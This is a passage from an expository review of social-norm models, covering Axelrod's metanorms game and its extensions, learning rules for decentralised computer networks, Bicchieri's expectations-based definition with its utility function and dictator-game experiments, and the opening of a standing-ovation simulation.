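The good newcomers in this comparison never punish anyone, so admitting only them adds second-order free-riders in every generation, with no defectors to put them at a disadvantage. Newcomers who both cooperated and punished would have been a fairer test of a strict admissions policy. Yamamoto and colleagues describe their model as a highly abstract version of the choice between strict and lenient immigration policies, but it can't support advice on that choice while its good newcomers ignore every violation they see.

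### Milder treatment of bystanders

All of this assumes that agents punish a silent bystander as harshly as a defector. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that people do. They quote the sociologists Toshio Yamagishi and Nobuyuki Takahashi, who observed that people may grumble at someone who is late for a meeting but seldom at colleagues who don't complain about the lateness.

To make the game more realistic, they divided both metapunishment payoffs by ten. A bystander now lost 0.9 points for each metapunishment, and the agent delivering it lost 0.2. The norm collapsed quickly and did not recover.

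Mahmoud and colleagues object in their 2010 paper that this result is obvious, since an agent may lose much more by punishing a defector than by being caught doing nothing. The arithmetic supports them, because at full vengefulness, extra vengefulness is now an advantage only when boldness is above 0.14. Boldness settles at 0.024, so the cooperative stable state no longer exists. The result is still important. Axelrod's game shows that a group can sustain a norm for a long time if it punishes those who ignore an offence as severely as the offenders, but the metanorm does very little if that punishment is mild.

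### Does the problem just move up a level?

One objection to metanorms is older than Axelrod's game, and *The hidden economy of esteem* traces it through a generation of social theorists, beginning with James Buchanan in 1975. If free-riding explains why people don't keep the streets clean, although they would all prefer clean streets, it should also explain why they have no effective norm against littering. Everyone would rather leave the scolding of litterers to others. A metanorm requires people to also scold those who don't scold, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it only moves the free-rider problem up a level.

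Axelrod's game works without a third level of punishment because a single vengefulness value governs how readily an agent punishes both defectors and bystanders who fail to punish them. If the two could vary separately, an agent could punish defectors but ignore silent bystanders. It would keep the points it would have lost by punishing bystanders, and nobody would punish it for ignoring them. With a single value, an agent can stop punishing bystanders only by also becoming lenient towards defectors, and other agents punish that leniency.

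The reply works inside the model, but the model assumes, and does not explain, the link between punishing defectors and punishing those who let them off. Galan and Izquierdo think the norm would be unlikely to last without this link, since agents that followed the norm and left enforcement to others would gain an advantage. Some later simulations with separate traits have nevertheless produced norms. Even in a population where everyone punishes every defection, a separate willingness to punish silent bystanders would drift, because there would be none to punish and the trait would not affect payoffs. Vengefulness drifts in the same way when nobody defects.

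The objection succeeds against metanorms as a general solution. The linked version avoids the regress by relying on a narrower claim, that whoever punishes violators also severely punishes those who tolerate them. Researchers can check this claim, and it might hold in some societies but not others, or for people but not for LLM agents.

Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, found a metanorm among the Turkana of Kenya, who go to war against other ethnic groups without any central authority to make them fight. Informal punishment by peers keeps people taking part, and tolerating a shirker could get others killed. When Mathew presented Turkana subjects with short descriptions of imagined situations, they wanted to punish people who failed to sanction wrongdoers. But Axelrod's result requires the penalty for a bystander to be as harsh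 as the one for the shirker, and strong feelings about imagined cases may not lead to such a penalty in practice.

The subjects also wanted to punish people who punished others irresponsibly. Axelrod's agents cannot do this, because they can be punished only for defecting or for failing to punish.

People may also have reasons to punish that the game leaves out. An agent in the metanorms game benefits from punishing a defector mainly because it avoids metapunishment. Galan and Izquierdo point to research suggesting that people enjoy punishing wrongdoers. If that enjoyment makes up for the trouble and risk, people will punish without the threat of metapunishment, and the regress never starts.

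## Separate punishments, unequal groups, learning and networks

Axelrod's two games assume that all agents can punish equally hard, that they all meet one another, and that they improve by copying strategies they could hardly know about. Few real groups satisfy these assumptions. The metanorms game also gives each agent a single vengefulness value for punishing defectors and for punishing those who fail to punish them. Later researchers relaxed these assumptions to see whether the norm would survive.

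### Two kinds of punishment

Axelrod thought the norm depended on a single value setting both kinds of punishment. If the two could vary separately, he argued, agents might first stop punishing bystanders and, once others had done the same, stop punishing defectors too.

In *The evolution of metanorms*, Prietula and Conway (2009) tested this by giving each agent a third trait, metavengeance, the probability that it punishes a bystander it has seen doing nothing. Vengefulness then governed only the punishment of defectors. The norm still took hold in 100 runs of 1,000 generations. Boldness, vengefulness and the number of defections did not differ significantly from those in the linked game, and metavengeance ended up about 40 per cent lower than vengefulness. Prietula and Conway concluded that separate tendencies are more efficient, because a group can keep the same norm while being less ready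 to punish bystanders.

Less metavengeance is enough because even a low level makes punishing a defector better than ignoring the defection. Let M be metavengeance and S the chance that any given agent sees a defection. A witness loses 2 points by punishing the defector and can expect to lose 162 × S × M points by doing nothing. When S is 0.25, punishing is the better choice if M exceeds about 0.05. Agents in the linked game punish bystanders far more readily than this, so M could be much lower and punishing defectors would still be the better choice. Lowering M saves little once the norm is in place, though, because agents rarely defect and so there are few bystanders to punish.

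Galan and Izquierdo expected the norm to fail in the long run without the link. A run of 1,000 generations is too short to prove them wrong, since even in the linked game most of the collapses they observed came much later. The separate version may also be less durable. In the linked game, a visible defection usually raises vengefulness. With separate traits, it raises vengefulness but lowers metavengeance, because an agent that punishes a bystander loses 2 points and gains no protection. When nobody defects, both traits drift. If metavengeance gets close to zero, the agents are in effect playing the norms game again, in which vengefulness decays.

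Prietula and Conway's program also mixed traits as it copied them, so a new agent could get its boldness from one successful agent and its vengefulness from another. The other rebuilt versions lack this step, and its effect on the result is unknown. The experiment does show that the norm doesn't unravel quickly when the punishments are separated, although Axelrod's argument might suggest that it would.

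### A strong group and a weak group

Axelrod also used his games to study dominance. He split the population into a strong group of 20 agents and a weak group of 10. A defection hurts only the members of the other group, and only they can punish it. A weak defector loses 9 points for each punishment, but a strong one loses only 3. With metanorms, agents also punish members of their own group who do not punish the other group's defections. Each agent copies strategies only from its own group.

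Strong agents can defect much more freely than weak ones under these rules. If all ten weak agents see and punish a strong agent's defection, that agent loses 30 points. A weak agent punished by all 20 strong agents loses 180. Against fully vengeful opponents, a strong agent gains on average by defecting if S is below 0.1, while a weak agent gains only if S is below about 0.017.

Axelrod found that size and strength help a group only if there are metanorms. Without them, both groups ended up with high boldness and low vengefulness. Strength makes each punishment more harmful to the defector, but it gives no individual a reason to punish. In the one-group game, a punisher lowers a competitor's score. With two groups, the defector belongs to the other group, so the punisher falls 2 points behind the lenient members of its own group, who benefit just as much from any deterrence.

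Metanorms supply the missing reason to punish. That reason is stronger in the larger group, where 19 fellow members, instead of nine, might punish a bystander who doesn't punish a defection. After adding metanorms, Axelrod found that the strong group could restrain the weak group more easily than the weak group could restrain it.

Prietula and Conway repeated this experiment, again with 100 runs of 1,000 generations, and confirmed only some of its results. Metanorms lowered boldness and raised vengefulness, and the strong group defected more than the weak one. But average boldness stayed above the middle of its range in both groups, so they concluded that metanorms had not established a norm against defection in either.

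Separating the two punishments changed this, but only for the weak group. Its average boldness fell to 1.61 on a scale from 0 to 7, while the strong group remained as bold as before. Strong agents became more vengeful towards weak defectors and had little metavengeance towards their own bystanders. With a single value, a strong agent that readily punishes weak defectors must punish its own group's bystanders just as readily, losing 2 points each time. With separate values, selection can reduce that loss without weakening the punishment of weak defectors.

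Prietula and Conway describe the outcome as a norm against *others* defecting. They use a lenient standard, counting a norm as established when boldness is below the midpoint. The weak group's 1.61 equals a boldness of 0.23, whereas Galán and colleagues would have required 1/7 or less, together with high vengefulness. The weak agents had little vengefulness of any kind, so their restraint depended entirely on the other group's punishments. An observer who counted only the weak group's defections would see a healthy norm, even though the strong group can defect almost at will.

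### Learning without seeing other agents' strategies

Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to use metanorms in computer systems that have no central control. In a peer-to-peer network, where users' computers supply files to one another, a computer can save bandwidth by downloading files without sharing any. In a wireless sensor network, a sensor can save energy by not sharing its readings. Axelrod's evolutionary process doesn't suit such systems because nobody can delete the low scorers and duplicate the high scorers.

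The researchers first replaced reproduction with copying. Agents now stayed in the game, and those that did badly adopted a more successful agent's strategy. When they copied the single best agent, the norm was in place after 100 steps but had collapsed after a million. The top scorer may have just been lucky. Mahmoud and colleagues compare it to a student who gets the best mark in an exam by cheating unnoticed. If the whole class then cheats the same way, many of them will be caught. When agents instead copied a randomly chosen agent with an above-average score, the norm was still in place in all runs after a million steps.

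They then restricted metapunishment so that only agents that had seen a defection could punish those who ignored it. Under this rule, the norm collapsed in every run of a million steps.

The new rule has such a large effect because a third agent must now see both the defection and the bystander's inaction, so its chance of catching the bystander falls from S to S². If all agents are fully vengeful and one with a boldness of 1/7 defects, a witness that doesn't punish it loses about 15 points on average under Axelrod's rule. Under the stricter rule, the witness loses about 1.7, slightly less than the 2 points it would lose by punishing. Small defections therefore now do little to restore vengefulness after it has drifted down.

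Copying has a further problem, which is that agents have to know one another's private strategies. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm called BV learning (for boldness and vengefulness), in which each agent learns from its own results. It keeps three separate scores:

- *Defection score:* the points the agent gains by defecting, minus those it loses to punishment for it.
- *Punishment score:* the points it loses by punishing defectors and bystanders.
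- *Omission score:* the points it loses to metapunishment.

After each round, in which it has four opportunities to defect, the agent adds up these scores and the harm it suffered from other agents' defections. If the total is at least the population's average, it changes nothing. Otherwise it adjusts its strategy as follows:

1. With a probability of 1 per cent, it picks a new boldness and vengefulness at random and skips the remaining steps.
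2. It lowers its boldness by 1/7 if its defection score is negative, and raises it by 1/7 if not.
3. It lowers its vengefulness by 1/7 if its punishment score is worse than its omission score, and raises it by 1/7 if not.

For example, suppose an agent defects once and two others punish it. Its defection score is 3 − 18 = −15. It also punishes three defectors, so its punishment score is −6. Another agent punishes it once for failing to punish a defector, so its omission score is −9. If its total is below average, it becomes less bold and more vengeful.

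With this algorithm the norm was in place in all runs after a million steps, even when only direct witnesses could metapunish.

| How agents change their strategy | Who can punish a bystander | After a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the best agent | Anyone who sees the inaction | Collapse |
| Copy a random above-average agent | Anyone who sees the inaction | Norm in place |
| Copy a random above-average agent | Only those who also saw the defection | Collapse |
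| BV learning | Anyone who sees the inaction | Norm in place |
| BV learning | Only those who also saw the defection | Norm in place |

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this success to the small steps. A single lenient agent can prosper for a while, but the others reduce their vengefulness only slightly in response, so they can still punish it later.

Two other details of the algorithm probably matter as much. When nobody defects, all agents have the same score for the round, so none is below average and none changes its strategy or tries a random one. Vengefulness drifts in this situation in Axelrod's game, but BV learning prevents the drift. The other detail is how the third step handles ties. If a below-average agent has neither punished anyone nor been metapunished, both scores are zero, and the algorithm resolves the tie by making the agent more vengeful. Like the choice between copying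 tied agents once or twice, this rule has little to do with norms but favours the norm.

BV learning keeps strategies private, but each agent still needs the average score of the whole population. In a large network, somebody would have to collect the scores, and agents would have to report them honestly. Mahmoud and colleagues hoped to remove the need for this average by having agents compare their results with their own past performance.

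### Who can see whom

Whether an agent can witness a defection also depends on whom it meets. Galán and colleagues ran the metanorms game on 6,000 different networks of 50 agents. A defection still hurt everyone, but an agent could punish only the agents it was linked to. To punish a bystander, it needed a link to both the bystander and the defector, so the metanorm could apply only among three agents all linked to one another.

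More links give agents more punishing to do, but only links that close a triangle add pressure to do it. If an agent has ten neighbours and none are linked to each other, it may have ten defectors to punish, but nobody can punish it for letting them go. If all ten are linked to each other, the other nine can notice each time it fails to punish one of them.

The simulations, which ran for 50,000 generations, supported this reasoning. The norm was in place more of the time when agents belonged to more triangles and, for a given number of triangles, when they had fewer links. In three networks that Galán and colleagues examined more closely, the population spent 95, 50 and 5 per cent of the time in a state of collapse. The norm also survived in some sparse networks where their simplified mathematics predicted failure, perhaps because a few agents happened to form a tight cluster and the norm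 spread from there.

Whether a norm takes hold also depends on how links are distributed. In *Establishing norms with metanorms over interaction topologies*, Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) established norms on lattices, where agents are linked to their neighbours, and on small-world networks, which add a few long-distance shortcuts. On scale-free networks, where most agents have few links and a few hubs have very many, the hubs kept the norm from taking hold until the researchers changed how agents adapt their strategies. A hub has far more defectors to punish than other agents do, so vengefulness is a heavier burden for it.

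### A norm without metanorms?

*The Effects of Network Structure on the Emergence of Norms in Adaptive Populations* (2015) presents a network model without a metanorm. Its 1,000 agents play a version of the norms game with their neighbours for 5,000 steps. On the random and small-world networks, each agent has about 100 neighbours.

In this model, an agent with more neighbours is more likely to be seen defecting. If each of n neighbours notices a defection with probability W, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − W)ⁿ. The agent estimates this chance, with some error, and defects if its estimate is below its boldness. Every four rounds, it compares its total score with those of its neighbours. If its score is less than one standard deviation above their average, it copies a random neighbour whose score is at least that high. Scores accumulate over the whole run, so an agent may copy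 a neighbour that earned most of its points with a strategy the neighbour has since abandoned.

The simulations covered four levels of W, which the paper calls vigilance. These were the results on the random and small-world networks:

| Vigilance (W) | Chance that at least one of 100 neighbours notices | Boldness | Vengefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.2 | Almost 1 | Fell slightly | Fell |
| 0.01 | 0.63 | Fell | Stayed fairly high |
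| 0.001 | 0.10 | Rose slightly, then fell slowly | Stayed fairly high |

More vigilance can produce cooperation without a strong norm. When W is 0.1 or more, a defection is almost certain to have a witness, so even bold agents rarely defect and there is little selection against boldness. A few agents still defect because they misjudge the risk, and whoever punishes them loses points, so vengefulness falls. The resulting norm is weak by Axelrod's definition and would offer little protection if defections suddenly became harder to see.

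The middle level comes closest to an established norm. A defection earns an expected 3 − 9Wnv points, where v is the neighbours' average vengefulness. With 100 neighbours and a W of 0.01, this is 3 − 9v, so defecting is worthwhile only if v is below a third. Each agent notices few defections and so loses few points by being vengeful, but 100 neighbours together notice enough to deter defectors.

When W is 0.001, the formula gives 3 − 0.9v, which is always positive, yet boldness eventually fell here too. Defectors surrounded by other defectors lose more from their neighbours' defections than they gain from their own. Clusters of cooperators that formed by chance did better, and others copied them. Punishment contributed little to the fall in boldness, and vengefulness could drift.

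A second version of the model placed 10,000 agents on a grid, each with about 48 neighbours, and varied where those neighbours were. The population could settle into an almost fixed pattern when each agent's neighbours were all close by, but when they were scattered in small clusters or at random, individual agents kept changing their strategies even though the averages stayed much the same. According to the paper, this is some evidence that fragmented communities make norms less stable.

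These results depend heavily on the accumulating scores, so they are only weak evidence that a network can take the place of metanorms. When the modeller reset all scores every four rounds, as in Axelrod's game, populations with low vigilance went back to high boldness and low vengefulness. The starting levels of the two traits also strongly influenced where a run ended, especially on scale-free networks. The norm therefore survived without metanorms largely because agents copied whoever had accumulated the most points, including points from early luck. People may well imitate the rich in this way, but there is no reason for a computer program to do so if it can identify which of its own actions earned points.

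### What decides the outcome in a computer network

The link between the two punishments is the easiest assumption for a designer of a file-sharing or sensor network to satisfy. If all the computers run the designer's program, it can use one value for both. But if owners can modify the software, they can switch off the punishment of bystanders to save effort, and face no penalty for doing so. The version with separate traits then applies, and its long-run stability is unknown.

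Equal power is harder to arrange, because a computer that supplies many popular files can do more damage by refusing service than one that supplies few. The two-group game suggests that metanorms may then restrain only the weaker side.

Visibility and the rule for changing strategies appear to matter most. When only direct witnesses could metapunish, the norm collapsed in every run if agents copied one another and in none if they used BV learning, even with identical payoffs. A designer who can't guarantee that the computers will keep using a suitable learning rule would need to make violations, and failures to punish them, much easier to see.

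How well a metanorm, under which agents punish those who ignore violations, can be enforced depends on how the agents are connected. Sensors that exchange data with their nearest neighbours form many triangles, so a sensor that ignores a violation is likely to have a neighbour that also detected it. A file-sharing network that pairs strangers at random forms few triangles, so few agents are in a position to enforce the metanorm.

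Mahmoud and colleagues mention that groups whose members are reluctant to punish could also pay a central enforcer through a small levy. This costs little as long as violations are rare. But it introduces the central authority that the system's designers wanted to avoid, and the enforcer still has to find out who broke the rule.

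## Expectations and conditional compliance: Bicchieri's account

In Axelrod's games and the models built on them, agents avoid defecting mainly because others may punish them. They have no beliefs about what others will do or what others think is right. In *The Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri (2006) puts such beliefs at the core of her definition of social norms. The definition applies to mixed-motive games, such as social dilemmas.

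### When a norm exists and when people follow it

A rule is a social norm in a population, for a given type of situation, if a sufficiently large part of that population meets two conditions:

1. *Contingency:* they know that the rule exists and applies to situations of this type.
2. *Conditional preference:* they prefer to follow the rule in such situations, provided that they hold both of these expectations:
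   - *Empirical:* enough others follow the rule.
   - *Normative, with or without sanctions:* enough others think they ought to follow it. For some people this is sufficient. Others must also believe that those people want them to comply and may reward or punish them.

The two versions of the normative expectation cover people with different motives. Some feel obliged to comply once they accept that others' expectations are legitimate. Some comply to avoid a penalty or earn approval, and even they need only believe that a sanction is possible. Second-order free-riding is therefore a smaller threat than in Axelrod's games, at least until people notice that nobody punishes.

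Bicchieri calls people who meet both conditions conditional followers. They follow the rule only if they also hold the expectations. A norm exists when there are enough conditional followers, so it can exist while nobody obeys it. Suppose everyone in a town would return a lost wallet if they thought others did so and approved of it, but everyone believes that others keep the wallets they find. The town has a norm of returning wallets even though nobody returns them.

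The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an honest community that a large group of thieves moves into. The residents stop expecting honesty, see no reason to be honest themselves, and the norm probably ceases to exist. Under the 2006 definition, however, the norm would still exist, though unfollowed, as long as enough residents would be honest again if others were.

People can also avoid following a norm by staying out of situations where it applies. The Ik hunted alone so that they would not have to share, and mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and put them in debt.

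Personal belief in a rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for following it. Hamilton fought a duel although he thought duelling barbarous. Conversely, bribery may remain common and tolerated in a country where many people sincerely condemn corruption and the law forbids it. A person's disapproval of bribes is then a poor predictor of whether they will pay one.

Older research on attitudes points the same way. The encyclopedia cites a 1934 report by Richard LaPiere, who found widespread anti-Chinese attitudes in the United States but observed tolerant behaviour. In 1969 Lyle Warner and Melvin DeFleur reported that discriminatory behaviour depended mainly on what people believed society said they should do, rather than on what they personally thought right. If that holds generally, a campaign against a harmful practice can work by correcting people's beliefs about others, which Andrighetto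 and Vriens consider much easier than changing moral convictions.

Bicchieri calls the definition a rational reconstruction. People do not have to run through its conditions before they act, and she thinks that most compliance is automatic. Someone who always tells the truth may never have wondered what they would do in a world of habitual liars. If asked to imagine it, they might realise that they would start lying too, and that their honesty had depended on other people's. Such conditional preferences may become apparent only when expectations fail.

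### From a dilemma to a coordination game

Bicchieri also expresses the theory as a utility function, a formula for how much a player values each outcome. A player's utility is their material payoff, minus a penalty if somebody breaks the norm:

Uᵢ(s) = πᵢ(s) − kᵢ × max max {πₘ(s₋ⱼ, Nⱼ(s₋ⱼ)) − πₘ(s), 0}

Here, s is the list of all players' choices, and πᵢ(s) is player i's material payoff. Player j is the one who breaks the norm, and Nⱼ(s₋ⱼ) is what the norm requires of j, given what the others do. The expression in braces is what another player, m, loses because j did not comply. The second maximum selects the player who loses most. The first maximum covers cases where it is unclear who broke the norm, and has no effect in a two-person dilemma. The sensitivity of player i to the norm is kᵢ, which is zero or more.

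In a prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector might get 5 points, mutual cooperators 3 each, mutual defectors 1 each and a lone cooperator 0. The norm requires a player to cooperate with a cooperator but does not cover how to treat a defector. Mutual defection therefore does not break the norm, and each player keeps the 1 point.

If you defect on a cooperator, the other player gets 0 instead of 3. The largest loss is therefore 3, and your utility is 5 − 3k, compared with 3 if you had cooperated. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if both players have a k of at least 2/3. At exactly 2/3 a player is indifferent between the two choices, and above it defecting on a cooperator is strictly worse.

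The victim's utility falls too. Bicchieri assumes that people who are sensitive to a norm dislike being cheated as well as cheating, so a lone cooperator gets 0 − 3k. If both players have a k of 1, the game becomes:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **You defect** | 2, −3 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination game. If the other player cooperates, you get 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. If the other player defects, you get −3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Either way you do best by matching the other player, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Both players prefer mutual cooperation, unlike the two drivers on the narrow road, who don't mind which side they use.

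What you do now depends on what you expect. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating gives you 3p − 3(1 − p) on average, and defecting gives you 2p + (1 − p). Cooperating is at least as good when

6p − 3 ≥ p + 1, which means p ≥ 0.8.

So even a player who cares about the norm will defect if they put the chance of cooperation at 75 per cent. For other values of k, the required probability is (1 + 3k)/(6k − 1):

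| Sensitivity to the norm (k) | Lowest probability at which cooperating pays |
|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.53 |

The threshold never drops below 0.5, however sensitive a player is. For very sensitive players the material payoffs hardly matter, and the penalties for cheating and for being cheated are equal, so they do whatever the other player is more likely to do. If the penalty applied only to cheating, the threshold would be 0.5 at k = 1 and 0.2 at k = 2.

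Bicchieri's example has payoffs of 4, 2, 1 and 0 and a k of 2. She writes that a player will cooperate if the chance of meeting another norm-follower is above one half. With these numbers, however, her function gives a threshold of 5/7, or about 0.71, even if every norm-follower cooperates, so cooperation is harder to sustain in her model than she suggests.

Bicchieri distinguishes norm-followers from people who are simply kind. A benevolent person would rather be cheated than cheat, while a norm-follower may prefer the reverse. A pure altruist keeps cooperating even after learning that the other player has defected. An experimenter can't tell these motives apart just by observing cooperation, and has to find out or change what each person expects.

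The function includes empirical expectations, through p, but omits the normative expectations in the definition because it applies when a norm is already in force. *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms* (Bicchieri and Sontuoso, 2020) describes a later version that includes more of the definition's conditions. In this version, players may know of several rules, such as equality and reciprocity, and they assign probabilities to the actions that might count as appropriate. A player's concern for the norm disappears if that player does not believe that all the others will follow some rule.

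In both versions k is given, as vengefulness is at the start of Axelrod's games. The function shows how people who care about a norm will behave, but not why they care.

### When words and deeds conflict

If both expectations matter, changing either one should change behaviour. Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, tested this with the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Before deciding, the dictators received information about earlier participants:

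- Two groups learned what most of them had done. One was told that most had made a generous offer, the other that most had made a selfish one.
- Two groups learned what most of them thought one ought to do, which again was generous in one group and selfish in the other.
- Further groups received both kinds of information, which sometimes conflicted.

Both kinds of message influenced the dictators' expectations and choices when the messages did not conflict. When one message pointed to generosity and the other to selfishness, only the information about what people had done made a difference. In these cases, the dictators' own expectations about what others did also predicted their choices, while their beliefs about what others thought right had no significant further effect.

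This fits the theory in the case where others say people should give but keep the money themselves. The empirical condition fails, so a conditional follower has no reason to give. Generosity would be harder to explain in the reverse case, where others give but say that people needn't, because on Bicchieri's account nobody then expects dictators to give. Dictators might follow a descriptive norm, or they might think other people's actions show their real opinions better than their words do. If people do infer approval from conduct, empirical and normative expectations move together and their effects become hard to separate statistically.

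In *Words or deeds*, Xiao and Bicchieri (2012) offered dictators in a dictator game information about either what others did or what others approved of. Most took the information when it was free, and they chose to learn about approval as often as behaviour. But more than 80 per cent would not pay even a very small amount for it. A norm may therefore fail to influence people because nobody brings it to their attention.

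Participants in the 2009 dictator game received a summary of other people's behaviour, whereas those in *Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance* (Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues, 2022) could watch one another over time. The participants were 842 students at the University of Pennsylvania, each of whom chose a charity. The student and the charity both started with $10, and the student could give the charity up to $10, take up to $10 from it, or do neither. Nobody's choice affected the other students or their charities. Separate surveys showed that people regarded taking as the least appropriate choice, and students expected others not to take.

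Each student made one decision alone, then 19 more in a fixed group of two or four, with a new endowment each time. In one third of the design, students never learned what the others in their group did. In another third, they saw a running table of everyone's choices. In the final third, they saw the table and also learned whether the others had correctly answered a question about when Philadelphia's baseball team last won the World Series. This was meant to give them a slight sense of having something in common.

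| What students saw | Change in the average amount left to the charity after the first decision |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the others | −$0.49 |
| The others' choices | −$2.19 |
| The others' choices and quiz answers | −$0.75 |

Without the quiz answers, a student left the charity about 24 cents less in the next round for every dollar that the rest of the group took on average, but seeing the others give had no significant effect. The researchers suggest that people interpret what they see in their own favour, since following a good example costs money. With the quiz answers, each dollar taken by others reduced what a student left by 12 cents, each dollar given raised it by 20 cents, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

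The drop in the second row supports the claim that compliance depends on what others do. No one could punish anyone, and another student's greed did not make one's own charity less deserving. But the experiment doesn't isolate empirical expectations. In a follow-up with 174 students, the researchers found evidence that seeing others take also made taking seem less inappropriate, so normative expectations had shifted too.

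The evidence about social closeness is weaker. The researchers acknowledge that they would have needed another treatment, with random quiz results, to rule out an effect of merely showing extra information. The stakes were also low, because only one student in each session of 12 to 18 was paid according to a choice they made.

The first-round results are more awkward for the theory. Between 42 and 45 per cent of the students took money before seeing what anyone else did, although the surveys had found both expectations in place. Bicchieri and colleagues can reply that some students care little about the norm, or need to see more compliance than others do. The definition allows for both, since it requires only a "sufficiently large" group of followers, and each person's threshold can differ. This is realistic, but it means that almost any level of compliance fits the theory unless researchers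 measure thresholds or sensitivity to the norm beforehand.

Normative expectations have a clearer effect when the person affected can respond. In a 2010 experiment by Bicchieri and Alex Chavez, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a proposer could split $10 equally, keep $8, or let a coin flip decide between the two. The other player could reject the result, leaving both with nothing. Most participants believed that others considered both the equal split and the coin flip fair.

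Proposers chose the coin most often when the other player would know they had used it. When the other player knew about the coin but couldn't tell whether a proposer had used it, the most common choice was to keep $8. The belief that keeping $8 outright was unfair evidently restrained many proposers only while others could catch them. Bicchieri included sanctions in her definition to account for such people.

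A trust experiment by Xiao and Bicchieri, also from 2010, shows what people do when the norms of reciprocity and equality conflict. An investor could send money to a trustee, who could then send some back. When both had started with the same amount, most trustees returned something. When the investor had started with twice as much, returning money would have increased the inequality between them, and most trustees kept everything. When the two norms conflicted, people tended to follow the one that left them better off.

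### Violations that harm nobody

Daniel Hausman critically assessed Bicchieri's definition of norm-driven preferences in 2008. One difficulty is visible in the utility function itself, which measures a violation by the largest material loss to any one person. Breaking a rule that protects a thousand people therefore counts no more than breaking one that protects a single person, if the largest individual loss is the same. The later version that Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe avoids this by adding up the losses.

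Neither version easily handles norms whose violation does others no material harm. Examples are wearing a bright yellow suit to a funeral and, for a gentleman, declining a duel, which spared his challenger the risk of being shot. The penalty in both cases is zero unless the modeller has already included offence or honour in the payoffs, which means building the norm into them before applying the formula.

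This objection affects the function more than the theory, because the definition itself fits duelling well. The function is a tool for dilemmas over money or other resources, where breaking a norm usually leaves somebody worse off.

### Attitudes instead of expectations

Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood proposed a rival definition in 2013. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they count a principle as a norm in a group if a significant proportion of members hold normative attitudes that support it, and a significant proportion know this. These are people's own attitudes, such as judging that everyone should keep promises or feeling indignant when someone doesn't. The definition requires neither compliance nor a conditional preference.

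The two definitions often agree, but they come apart in cases like these:

| Case | Attitudes (Brennan and colleagues) | Expectations (Bicchieri) |
|---|---|---|
| Most people privately reject a rule but follow it because they believe that others comply and approve | No norm | A norm, and people follow it |
| Most people condemn bribery and know that others do, but would go on paying bribes even if everyone else stopped | A norm against bribery | No norm against bribery |
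| Most people think cruelty wrong, know that others agree, and would refrain from it whatever others did or thought | A norm | A moral rule, but not a social norm |

Brennan and colleagues hold that norms function to make people accountable to one another. A norm differs from a mere practice because it gives members of a group a shared standard by which to praise and blame each other. On this view the second case is not a mistake, because people who all condemn bribery have a standard by which to reproach a briber, even if they're all hypocrites.

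Defenders of Bicchieri's account can point to evidence that personal attitudes often predict behaviour poorly. Hamilton's case is also a serious problem for the rival definition, which bases norms on those attitudes. On that definition, if most of Hamilton's peers had secretly shared his disapproval of duelling, they would have had no duelling norm, although each would still have felt compelled to fight. Expectations better explain why people comply and what would make them stop. The attitudes account is more useful for asking what standards a group holds its members to, including standards they fail to meet.

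### How expectations come to be shared

In the game with a k of 1, a group whose members all expect 90 per cent of the others to cooperate will cooperate, while a group whose members expect 70 per cent will defect. Each group then sees behaviour that supports its decision, so neither has a reason to change. Bicchieri's theory explains why each outcome lasts but not how the members arrived at their first estimate. The encyclopedia entry she co-wrote lists the origin of normative expectations as an open question.

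Bicchieri argues that people form expectations about a new situation by comparing it with familiar ones and applying the rules they associate with those. The same transfer of money might look like a purchase, a gift or a bribe, and people expect others to do and approve of different things in each case. This explains how strangers can share expectations from the start if they learned similar rules elsewhere, but not where those rules came from.

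Talking can also align people's expectations. When participants in social dilemma experiments discuss the game beforehand, even briefly, almost all of them cooperate. Bicchieri and Azi Lev-On reported in 2007 that talking about unrelated matters does not have this effect, so a general feeling of fellowship is probably not the reason. Promises seem to matter most, but a promise reassures others only if they already expect people to keep their word, and keeping one's word is itself a norm. Bicchieri then used simulations to study how expectations form when there is no earlier norm to support them.

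## How norms arise from following others: Bicchieri's simulations

At the end of a concert, the whole audience may be standing within a minute, though nobody agreed to stand or gave a signal. *On the emergence of descriptive norms*, by Muldoon, Lisciandra, Bicchieri and two colleagues (2014), uses the standing ovation as a small-scale example of how descriptive norms begin. Such norms cover matters like skirt lengths, table manners and the number of kisses in a greeting, where no option is better in itself. People have their own tastes in these matters but also want, to some degree, to do what others do.

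### An ovation in one formula

Everyone starts out seated. In each round, each person who is still sitting stands up with this probability:

propensity = σ × (share of the audience standing) + (1 − σ) × q

Here q is the person's own inclination to stand, whatever the others do. The weight σ (sigma) is social sensitivity. Near 0 the person ignores the audience, and near 1 the person does little except copy it. For somebody with a weak inclination of 0.1, the formula gives these values:

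| Social sensitivity (σ) | Nobody standing | 10% standing | 50% standing | Everyone else standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.82 |

Sensitive people rarely stand first, but they are the quickest to join a crowd. The rows show the same value when the share of people standing equals q. Above that share, more sensitivity makes a person more likely to stand, and below it, less likely.

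If σ is 0.5 and q is 0.1, about 5 per cent of the audience stands in the first round. The propensity of the rest to stand then rises to 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.075, so about 12 per cent are standing after the second round. By the same calculation, 64 per cent are standing after six rounds and 97 per cent after ten.

The simulated hall held 1,089 agents on a 33 by 33 grid, all facing the stage. Muldoon and colleagues ran each setting 100 times and stopped a run after 1,000 steps if anyone was still sitting. At one second per step, that is nearly 17 minutes, which they took to be about the longest an ovation could last.

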